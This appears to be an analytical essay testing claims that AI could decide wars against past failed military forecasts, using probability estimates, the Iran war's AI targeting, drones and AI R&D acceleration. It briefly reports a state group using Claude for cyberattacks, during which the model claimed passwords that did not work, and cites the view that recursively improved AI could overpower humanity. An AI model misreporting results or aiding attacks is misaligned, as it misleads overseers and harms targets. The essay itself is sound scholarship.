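The Gulf War is a poor model if Stephen Biddle is right that Iraqi mistakes mattered as much as American technology. But Aschenbrenner's argument does not depend on that comparison, because he expects weapons far more advanced than those of 1991, including new weapons of mass destruction thousands of times as powerful as today's.

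The step from inventions to armed forces is harder to accept. AI agents in a data centre could design a drone in an afternoon, but someone still has to build and test it, mass-produce it and train people to use it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do the manufacturing and that the leading economy could grow by tens of percent a year. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow things down.

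He also describes a shorter route that needs hardly any factories, in which superhuman hackers might shut down an opponent's forces. A lead of a few months could then be enough. Much of his case for a sudden threshold depends on this possibility.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach compares the essay's dated forecasts with events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. That record is evidence about how soon superintelligence might come, but not much evidence about what it would do in a war.

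### Superweapons and sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. It might come from better drones, new electromagnetic weapons or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, leaving rivals at the leader's mercy.

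Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, and Schmidt describe a route they call "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research without people. If one system works at 100 times human speed and its owner runs 10,000 copies, they are equivalent to a million researchers. The three cautiously assume that all this labour might speed up progress only tenfold, which would still put a decade of AI development into one year. In their account, superintelligence follows if the process does not level off quickly. They give no date for this.

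The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. The comparison supports the paper's argument less than intended, because Hernán Cortés took about two years to bring down the Aztec capital, and he was helped by tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not recommend racing for a monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close, through cyberattacks on its training runs or missile strikes on its data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied in 2025 that the analogy is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but a state that sabotaged an AI project would have to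 attack first, based on an estimate of how close the project was to the threshold.

### A first strike by computer

RAND's own work is more tentative. Mitre (2025) asked in his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, all as good as the best 1 percent. His five problems include a sudden "wonder weapon", a slower shift in the military balance, and a dangerous race to develop AGI first. His example of a wonder weapon is an AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in enemy computers so well that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a term from nuclear strategy for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them.

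The argument that AI could make cyberattacks decisive has some support. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water companies often leave known software flaws unfixed for years because they cannot stop the machinery, and that an attacker needs only one flaw. But the damage would also have to last. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating the equipment by hand. A superhuman attack could hit everything at once and destroy transformers that take years to replace. No one has seen an attack like that, so we can't tell from existing cases how well a country would cope.

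RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, asks whether the greatest risk comes after AGI or in the uncertain period before it. In that earlier period, a government could start a war because it wrongly believed its rival was about to reach AGI, even if no such threshold existed.

### Numbers instead of genius

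Some threshold arguments do not assume superintelligence. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) examine how AI might affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against delegated command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They advise the American military to use AI for mass, deception, delegated command and resistance to hacking, which would mean changing how it usually fights.

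The case for mass is the closest to a threshold argument. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, RAND's researchers compared 300 excellent autonomous fighters, each worth nine of the enemy's aircraft, with 950 cheaper drones. They used a model from the First World War, evidently the square law of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of their number:

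Fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win, with about 300 left. The tipping point is 900 drones, because tripling the numbers cancels a ninefold advantage in quality.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft throughout the battle. If the battle breaks up into separate duels, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and the fighters win easily, by 2,700 to 950. Real air battles probably fall between the two. The result therefore depends on how well the drones can concentrate their attacks, which AI might improve.

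An essay in Small Wars Journal, a military affairs magazine, goes further and argues that war comes down to "mathematical attrition", so it would make little difference to planners if AGI never came. Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's, and the essay predicts that American industry could make hundreds of millions. Ukraine also needs many trained pilots, because people still fly most of its drones. AI that could fly the drones would remove that need.

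Governments make looser claims. The Pentagon's AI strategy says that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". China's leaders have made "intelligentization", their term for using AI throughout their forces, a top priority. RAND (2026) links this priority to their goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. Neither government has named a level of AI that would change how wars are won.

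| Argument | Threshold | Expected effect | Date | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence, with a lead of one to three years | Complete dominance, even over nuclear powers | AGI about 2027; superhuman agents by 2030 | An analogy with 1991; the capability does not exist |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI research without people, leading to superintelligence | Strategic monopoly | None | The capability does not exist |
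| Hendrycks and colleagues | An AI-made superweapon short of that | Subnuclear dominance | None | Only much weaker forms, in hacking and drones |
| Mitre | AI that can disable an enemy's computers in one strike | A large first-mover advantage | None; he imagines the announcement "in the next few years" | Smaller cyberattacks |
| Burdette | AI that lets large numbers of cheap weapons fight without pilots | Quantity beats quality | None | A mathematical model, and piloted drones in Ukraine |
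| Small Wars Journal | Mass production of AI-run drones | Victory by attrition | None | Ukraine's drone output |

### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American military relied heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a project to search drone video automatically, and now combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen. A Pentagon official put the number of users in September at more than 100,000 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

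Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives the clearest figures on speed. An American intelligence official said that staff could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, that software that recognises objects in images raised this to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. This fiftyfold gain is one official's estimate of his own side's system.

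American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven's users could have processed that many in three days at 5,000 a day. After the opening attacks, something other than target processing must have limited the pace of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting.

The opening attack hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nine months later, Khamenei's son leads Iran, and its forces still attack American bases and the few oil tankers that try to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as designed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

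Nobody can know how the war would have gone without Maven. But the war is the best test so far of the idea that much faster targeting wins wars, and the result is poor even though the opponent was far weaker than China or Russia. It does not test what superintelligence could do.

The evidence on accuracy is worse than the evidence on speed. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says a deadly strike on a school at Minab in Iran exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this does not establish that software chose the target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) examines American strikes in Somalia during Maven's early years and finds no evidence that the system reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, though other changes in the campaign could also explain the increase.

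Israel reported a similar jump in speed in Gaza, from 50 new targets a year to 100 a day. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, writes that outsiders cannot establish how well the Israeli systems perform, because armies keep the data secret and officers have reasons to call a strike a success. He also notes that misidentification caused about half of the incidents in which American forces harmed civilians between 2007 and 2012, before these tools existed, so human judgment is a poor benchmark for their accuracy.

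According to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026), Iran's envoy told the UN Security Council on 24 November that the United States had used Maven and Claude to choose targets and provide coordinates. Iran cited published reports rather than its own evidence.

### Drones and hacking

AI has had its largest measured effect on small drones. A drone pilot normally loses control when the enemy jams the radio link, but a module that a Ukrainian company sells for about $300 keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Steckler cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10-20 percent to 70-80 percent. At those rates, an army would need fewer than two drones for each one that arrives, down from five to ten.

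That is a large gain, but it mostly restores what jamming had taken away. The drones still often miss the exact point they aim at, and each needs at least one human pilot. The head of the company that makes the $300 module called the state of drone swarms "overstated" in January 2026. Part of the problem is that the best object-recognition software performs about 30 percent worse on the computers that fit on a small drone than in the laboratory. People also find ways to fool the software, as when American Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

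Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military AI, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI would probably be adopted fastest in hacking, because hacking already takes place inside computers and needs no supply lines. He also estimated that AI makes up only about 1 percent of the American defence budget.

Armed forces publish almost nothing about their cyber operations, so the best figures come from a company. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model as powerful and itself as vigilant. The operation was also espionage, and stealing files falls far short of disarming a country.

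### Slow adoption and human judgment

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer the superintelligence arguments. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They argue that AI laboratories can speed up the first step, but the other two move at the pace of institutions. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades.

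Narayanan and Kapoor treat military AI as an exception that needs separate analysis, and Sullivan, who teaches law at West Point, argues that it is a large exception. Companies move slowly because they suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. Armies fear falling behind an enemy, and much of the harm from a failed system falls on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. In its strategy, the Pentagon states that "speed wins" and threatens to review funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

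Sullivan is right about how quickly armies adopt software, but he shows only that they buy and use AI. His own point about secrecy means outsiders cannot tell how much it helps them.

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds that change is slower where AI has to be built into machines and units. He lists eight kinds of barrier, including culture, procurement, factories and testing, and notes that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. He thinks a total war against an equal opponent would remove many of these barriers. Such a war would not quickly increase the supply of the batteries, rare earth minerals and older types of chip that drones need, much of which comes from China. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applied Krepinevich's four elements to AI and judged that it was unlikely to fundamentally reshape military affairs, though the analysis predates the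 wars of 2026.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make a different objection in an article in *International Security* (2022). They describe current AI as a cheap way of making predictions, such as whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher. A decision also needs data and judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. When predictions become cheap, data and judgment become more valuable. Both are scarce in war, because enemies hide and lie and commanders often disagree about their aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make people more important in war.

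Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) applies the same view to the Iran war, and the war fits it well. Officers could use Maven to identify a building as a command post, but whether destroying it would bring Iran closer to accepting terms depended on what the American government wanted and how Iranians would react.

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about narrow systems, however, and AGI would by definition do more than predict. It might reason about Iran's reactions better than any general, but it could not settle what the American government ought to want unless the government handed over that choice too. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is strong against claims made for current targeting software but much weaker against Aschenbrenner's claims, because he assumes machines that outthink people at every stage.

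### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

*The Manhattan Trap* used nuclear deterrence as the test of whether superintelligence would be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent power could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they launched. In his scenario, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list similar capabilities, including a "transparent ocean", as possibilities rather than forecasts.

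Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that deterrence would probably survive even very advanced AI, because an attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at nearly the same moment. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is:

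0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent

One American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads, so the other 40 percent of cases could mean the loss of dozens of cities. A defender of the threshold would object that the chances of finding each submarine are not independent, because a new sensor that finds one would probably find the others. The odds of finding them all would then jump from poor to excellent.

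Missile defence would also have to be nearly perfect. Aschenbrenner cites the Iranian attack of April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99 percent of some 300 drones and missiles. If 1 percent of Russia's roughly 1,700 deployed nuclear warheads got through, about 17 would explode. Hendrycks and colleagues list an impermeable missile shield as a possible superweapon, but they also note that Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative failed to produce one despite its large budgets. They are therefore counting on AI to make such a shield possible.

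The country under threat would also respond, perhaps by building more launchers, scattering decoys and using its own AI to hide the launchers. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has suggested that AI could work as a "fog of war machine" that helps those who hide more than those who search. Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a rival that falls two years behind in an intelligence explosion may not have time to respond. The disagreement therefore depends on how suddenly the capability would appear.

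Parts of this claim can already be checked by measurement. Light and radar do not reach far into water, as O'Hanlon pointed out, and no amount of intelligence can change that. Anyone searching for submarines would have to combine faint traces of sound, heat or magnetism from a great many sensors. Engineers can estimate how many sensors that would take, and navies would probably notice a rival laying them.

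Other writers are vaguer. Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution's Outsized Impact on Deterrence* simply asserts that whoever wins the race to superintelligence will easily be able to launch devastating cyberattacks. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI. They expect AI to reshape the balance of power, partly through its effects on deterrence, but they present these as pathways with key uncertainties.

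Deterrence could also survive but become more dangerous. A government that feared losing its weapons might plan to launch them at the first warning, or let a machine pass on the order. The Soviet Union built a system of roughly this kind, Perimeter, in the 1980s because it feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond.

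## How far should the failed forecasts lower confidence in a threshold for AI?

The three failures give two reasons to doubt an AI threshold. Well-placed people sometimes announce military revolutions that never come, and a forecast can fail at several points between the invention and the victory. A short calculation for each reason shows roughly how much it should lower confidence and what that depends on. Nobody has measured the inputs, so the numbers are only illustrations.

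### How much a confident forecast proves

Take 100 technologies that somebody has proposed as the next military revolution, and suppose that 10 of them really are. Well-placed people, whom we can call heralds, announce some of these technologies with great confidence. Suppose they do so for 90 percent of the real revolutions and 30 percent of the false ones. They then announce 9 real revolutions and 27 false ones, so 9 of the 36 announcements are right. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

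P(real, given a herald) = (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25 percent

A confident forecast therefore raises the probability of a real revolution from 10 percent to 25, but the forecast is still three times as likely to be wrong as right. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| Case | Share of candidates that are real | Heralds appear if real | Heralds appear if false | Probability after a herald |
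|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Real cases are rarer | 2% | 90% | 30% | 6% |
| Real cases are commoner | 20% | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Heralds seldom raise false alarms | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Heralds often raise false alarms | 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Heralds miss half the real cases | 10% | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Heralds appear for everything | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

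Starting from 10 percent is plausible, since O'Hanlon's revised ratings put three of his 29 technologies, or about 10 percent, in the "revolutionary" class. But he was asking whether forces could do important new things, and an advantage that settles wars is much rarer. For a claim that AI will be decisive, the row that starts from 2 percent may be more accurate.

The failures of strategic bombing, Strategic Computing and network-centric warfare mainly affect our estimate of the false-alarm rate, the chance that serious people will predict a revolution when none is coming. The three cases show that this happens, but not how often. Someone who put the rate at 10 percent and the probability of an AI threshold at 50 percent, then raised the rate to 30 percent after reading about these cases, would lower the probability of a threshold to 25 percent.

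Several heralds should count for more than one, but only if they reached their views separately. In the starting case, a second independent herald would raise the probability to 50 percent and a third to 75. British and American airmen agreed about bombing partly because both had inherited the same worry about fragile cities. AI forecasters also share sources. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects alarmed statements that well-known forecasters made that autumn, and describes them as members of a small community whose most influential new evidence was a single report. Three people who have read the same report should count for more than one herald but much less than three.

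### Four discounts

The second calculation follows the chain of conditions. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI reaches the level some threshold argument names, a 60 percent chance that an armed force then fields it at scale, a 40 percent chance that it survives countermeasures, and a 50 percent chance that its effect then decides a war:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11

Someone much more doubtful about the technology might put the capability at 30 percent:

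0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.04

Tripling the chance of the capability raises the result only from 4 percent to 11. Even if the capability were certain, the result would be 12 percent, because the other three discounts would still apply. On these numbers, a sceptic could accept everything the AI companies say about their models and still expect no decisive effect.

The 11 percent and 25 percent figures measure different things, and multiplying them would be a mistake. The probabilities for fielding, countermeasures and decisive effect were already set low because past forecasts failed, and discounting again for unreliable forecasters would count the same failures twice.

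Both probabilities also depend on where the threshold lies. Pilotless drones are close, so the probability that they arrive should be near 90 percent, but few people think they would decide a war alone. A superintelligence might well decide one, but it is much less certain to exist by any given date. Raising the threshold makes victory more plausible and the capability less likely, so a writer who raises it should change both numbers.

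### Measured progress

Strategic Computing failed at the first condition, because its autonomous vehicle fell far short of its targets and no general expert system appeared. DARPA's managers had expected too much of the technology. Recent errors in forecasting AI have mostly been underestimates.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task about six times. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a curve to estimate the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. This 50 percent time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

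In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. A newer model had reached about twelve hours, though the 95 percent range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR had almost run out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

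It published an update with longer tasks on 20 November, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles every 3.6 months. That would be tenfold growth in a year:

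2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Other measures show the same trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2025 that the models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many tests into one index, which has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

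These measurements are better evidence than DARPA had in 1983. They are more like the yearly tests that helped its speech researchers than the staged drives that made its autonomous vehicle look more capable than it was. They also show a steady trend over several years, which DARPA's planners could not cite for vision or general expert systems.

### The pace of AI research

The arguments of Aschenbrenner and of Hendrycks and his co-authors depend not just on rising scores but on AI speeding up AI research, so that progress feeds on itself. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In September it still put the speed-up at only "at least" 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

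Between mid-August and late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

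In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also wrote that Anthropic's models may have crossed an early-warning line in the company's safety policy as early as July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public figure looked lower than the private evidence, which makes the acceleration more believable, since AI companies are usually suspected of exaggerating their progress.

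The following sum shows why a doubling alarms people. Suppose each further doubling of the pace requires as much progress as the company used to make in a year. At twice the old pace, that takes six months. At four times the old pace it takes three months, then six weeks, and so on:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

This is a simplified form of the reasoning in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where she says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The result depends on how much harder each doubling gets. If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes six months, which is fast but not explosive. If each needs four times as much, progress slows, with successive doublings taking 6, 12 and 24 months. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next twelve months, but said that it was not confident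 and that its understanding had changed several times during the work.

### Reasons to doubt the measurements

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on their cooperation. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered one co-author a job during the project and that the co-author had turned it down.

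OpenAI published much more evidence, which showed much less acceleration. Mother Jones notes that the company's progress had sped up only slightly on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79 percent) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent). Researchers credited people rather than AI with most of the main ideas behind the company's recent models.

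In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the popular charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses figures from inside the companies to calculate the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Forecasts based on the benchmarks would be 33 and 41 times as long. As METR acknowledges, part of the gap arises because it times contractors who are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would do the same job much faster. But Naam allows for a tenfold difference, and his gap is several times larger than that.

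Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so companies can train a model on millions of attempts. Progress may have been slower where success is harder to verify. METR tested this in its November update by asking models to design new evaluations for its staff. The staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

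As Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, AI capability has no true scale in the way temperature has degrees, so nobody can say whether a given rise in a test score is a large step or a small one. The scores are still useful, because a model that can complete a week's programming can do something that a model limited to five minutes' work cannot. But without a true scale, a straight line on a chart of scores doesn't show where a military threshold would lie.

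The evidence supports a high probability for capability if the threshold is expert programming or hacking, and 0.9 may even be too low. For superintelligence within ten years, 0.9 seems too high, because the doubling at Anthropic is one year old, comes from one company and rests on evidence that almost nobody has seen. An estimate of 0.3 would also be hard to defend, at least if it were that low because DARPA failed. Strategic Computing's failure was a good reason for doubt in 2016, but it is a much weaker one now that part of what the program tried to build exists.

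### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Bombing and networked warfare failed further along the chain, so they say more about the conditions that better AI does not satisfy by itself.

Fielding was slow or failed in all three cases. Bombing took more than four years to cripple the German economy, though two of the world's largest economies had put much of their industry into it. Guided bombs took twelve years to become most of what American aircraft dropped on Iraq, even though the military wanted them and had the money. The Army never fielded its Future Combat Systems.

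Software spreads faster, as Maven's 100,000 users show. AI companies themselves may be the fastest adopters anywhere. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents went from doing half a working day per researcher each day to 5.7 working days. But that costs money. The median researcher used about $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices. If every Maven user did the same on 250 days a year, the bill would be:

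100,000 × $2,400 × 250 = $60 billion a year

Few officers would need that much, and prices have been falling, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, it suggests that computing power could limit how widely an army uses the best models.

AI has more trouble with machines than with software. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen badly. One leading model of 2025 had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in a real kitchen. Armed forces need a great deal of work that is closer to making coffee than to writing software. The 60 percent seems reasonable for AI that runs on existing computers and generous for AI that has to be built into new weapons.

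Defenders can counter an attacker's technology without having anything as good. German engineers dispersed the ball-bearing plants, Iraqi insurgents hid among civilians, and al Qaeda fighters covered their positions with rock. People have already fooled military AI with cardboard boxes. But countermeasures sometimes fail too, as German fighters did once American bombers had long-range escorts.

The stakes are higher with AI because a rival can also copy it. Naam argues that Anthropic progressed rapidly largely because it was catching up with the leading companies. If so, a company that was behind closed the gap within about a year, and an early lead may be hard to keep. But these are American companies that hire from the same pool of engineers, and a hostile state without access to the best chips might catch up much more slowly. The 40 percent is the least certain number in the chain.

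**Decisive effect.** Both strategic bombing and the networked force were eventually fielded at great scale, and neither ended its war by itself. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating a probability from a few trials, adds one success and one failure to the record. With no successes in two trials, it gives:

(0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25 percent

Using 25 percent instead of 50 would cut the chain's probability from 11 percent to about 5. But 25 percent is probably too low, because the two cases were picked for having failed. Counting the atomic bomb as a success gives two in five, or 40 percent, though historians still argue about whether it decided the war with Japan. The Iran war adds some evidence for scepticism, since fifty times as many targets a day did not produce a settlement. So 50 percent looks a little high, unless AI differs in kind from these technologies.

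### The objection that the conditions are linked

Advocates of an AI threshold argue that AI differs from these earlier technologies. Bombers could not build more bombers, and military networks could not work out how to counter roadside bombs. A general AI could in principle do both. It could redesign factories, plan training, find an answer to each countermeasure and advise on how to end the war. Cotra, quoted in Mother Jones, expects the systems produced by the feedback loop to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and to overpower humanity easily in a conflict. She was describing a danger to everyone, including the state that built the AI, but the argument about capability is the same.

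This objection applies to the source of the numbers, because experience with bombers and radios might be no guide to a machine that can think. Multiplying the numbers is still valid, because each is already the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones did.

The disagreement can be written as one more probability. Let *q* be the chance that an AI at the threshold is the kind that brings the rest with it, and suppose that in that case fielding, countermeasures and decisive effect each have a 95 percent chance of working out. Together that makes about 86 percent. Otherwise they keep their old product of 12 percent. With capability at 0.9, the whole is:

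0.9 × (*q* × 0.86 + (1 − *q*) × 0.12)

| Value of *q* | Chance of a decisive effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 77% |

Raising *q* from 0 to 50 percent quadruples the answer, a larger effect than raising the chance of the capability from 30 to 90 percent. Most of the dispute over AI thresholds is therefore about *q*, and test scores provide only indirect evidence about it.

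Sceptics have four answers, the weakest of which is that today's models lack judgment. That is true, and it matters for present plans, but advocates of a threshold expect systems below it to lack something. This answer would be stronger if METR's new tests showed no improvement in judgment over several years while programming improved rapidly.

A better answer is that earlier forecasters also claimed their technology would remove the later obstacles. Douhet thought that bombing airfields first would leave the enemy with no means of defence, and Cebrowski and Garstka thought that a fast enough force would close off every enemy response. The claim was central to both promises of a quick victory, and it was false both times. This should lower *q*, though not to zero, because AI might solve problems its designers had not foreseen, which neither a bomber nor a data link could do.

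Then there is the matter of time. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to reach the troops, of which research and design take three. If AI does that part ten times as fast, the total becomes:

3 ÷ 10 + 7 = 7.3 years

Even if design were instant, building, testing and training would still take seven years. Advocates reply that robots would shorten those years too. That is possible, but the robots also have to be built, and the coffee-making result suggests they are far from ready. This objection doesn't apply to cyberattacks, which need almost no building, so the historical record gives the least reason to discount the version of the threshold argument based on a first strike by computer.

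The fourth answer is that the enemy will have AI as well. If both sides' systems are good at finding countermeasures, the third condition may be no easier to meet than before, and both armies could just adapt faster, roughly as happened with drones in Ukraine. This answer fails if one side is far enough ahead, though how far is unclear. Advocates can point to the calculation above, in which a lead of a few months becomes enormous, but the same calculation gives a steady race if research gets harder quickly enough.

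Together, these answers justify a low *q*, perhaps 10 percent or less, for any AI that resembles the current kind. The historical cases offer little guidance on superintelligence, and a *q* of one half would not contradict them. The failed forecasts should lower confidence a good deal in claims that targeting software, drone swarms or roughly human-level AGI will decide wars. They should lower it much less for superintelligence, where the main questions are whether anyone can build it and how long a lead would last.

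### The costs of error

How a government should respond to an 11 percent probability depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false forecast and from ignoring a correct one. The 1930s contain examples of both mistakes.

Belief in the knockout blow was harmful. It made giving way over Czechoslovakia easier, led ministries to plan for burials instead of homeless families, and helped persuade the RAF to prioritise bombers over fighters for years. The US Army later spent close to $20 billion trading armour for information it did not have.

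But fear of the bomber also led to useful defences. In June 1934 A. P. Rowe, an official at the Air Ministry, warned that Britain would probably lose the next war if it began within ten years, unless scientists found a new aid to air defence. His warning led to Henry Tizard's committee, whose work led to radar. The same fear led the government to fund shelters, air raid wardens and evacuation. When war broke out, about 1.5 million households had an Anderson shelter, a small steel hut half buried in the garden. A government that had expected only 15 casualties per ton might well have done less.

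The strong form of the forecast, that the bomber would always get through, was an argument against radar, since detecting bombers would be pointless if nothing could stop them. Rowe, Tizard and Dowding took the threat seriously but doubted that it was unstoppable. That combination led to the best preparations of the decade, which neither the forecast's firm believers at the Air Staff nor people who dismissed the danger would have made.

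Dismissing a real military revolution can also do harm. By 1940, France's leaders had concluded that tanks could not win quickly, and France lost the war in six weeks. Wrongly dismissing an AI threshold could do at least as much harm, and there might not be years to catch up.

A simple rule helps to separate the cases. If a precaution would prevent a loss *L* and costs *C*, it is worth taking when the probability *p* of the danger satisfies:

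*p* × *L* > *C*

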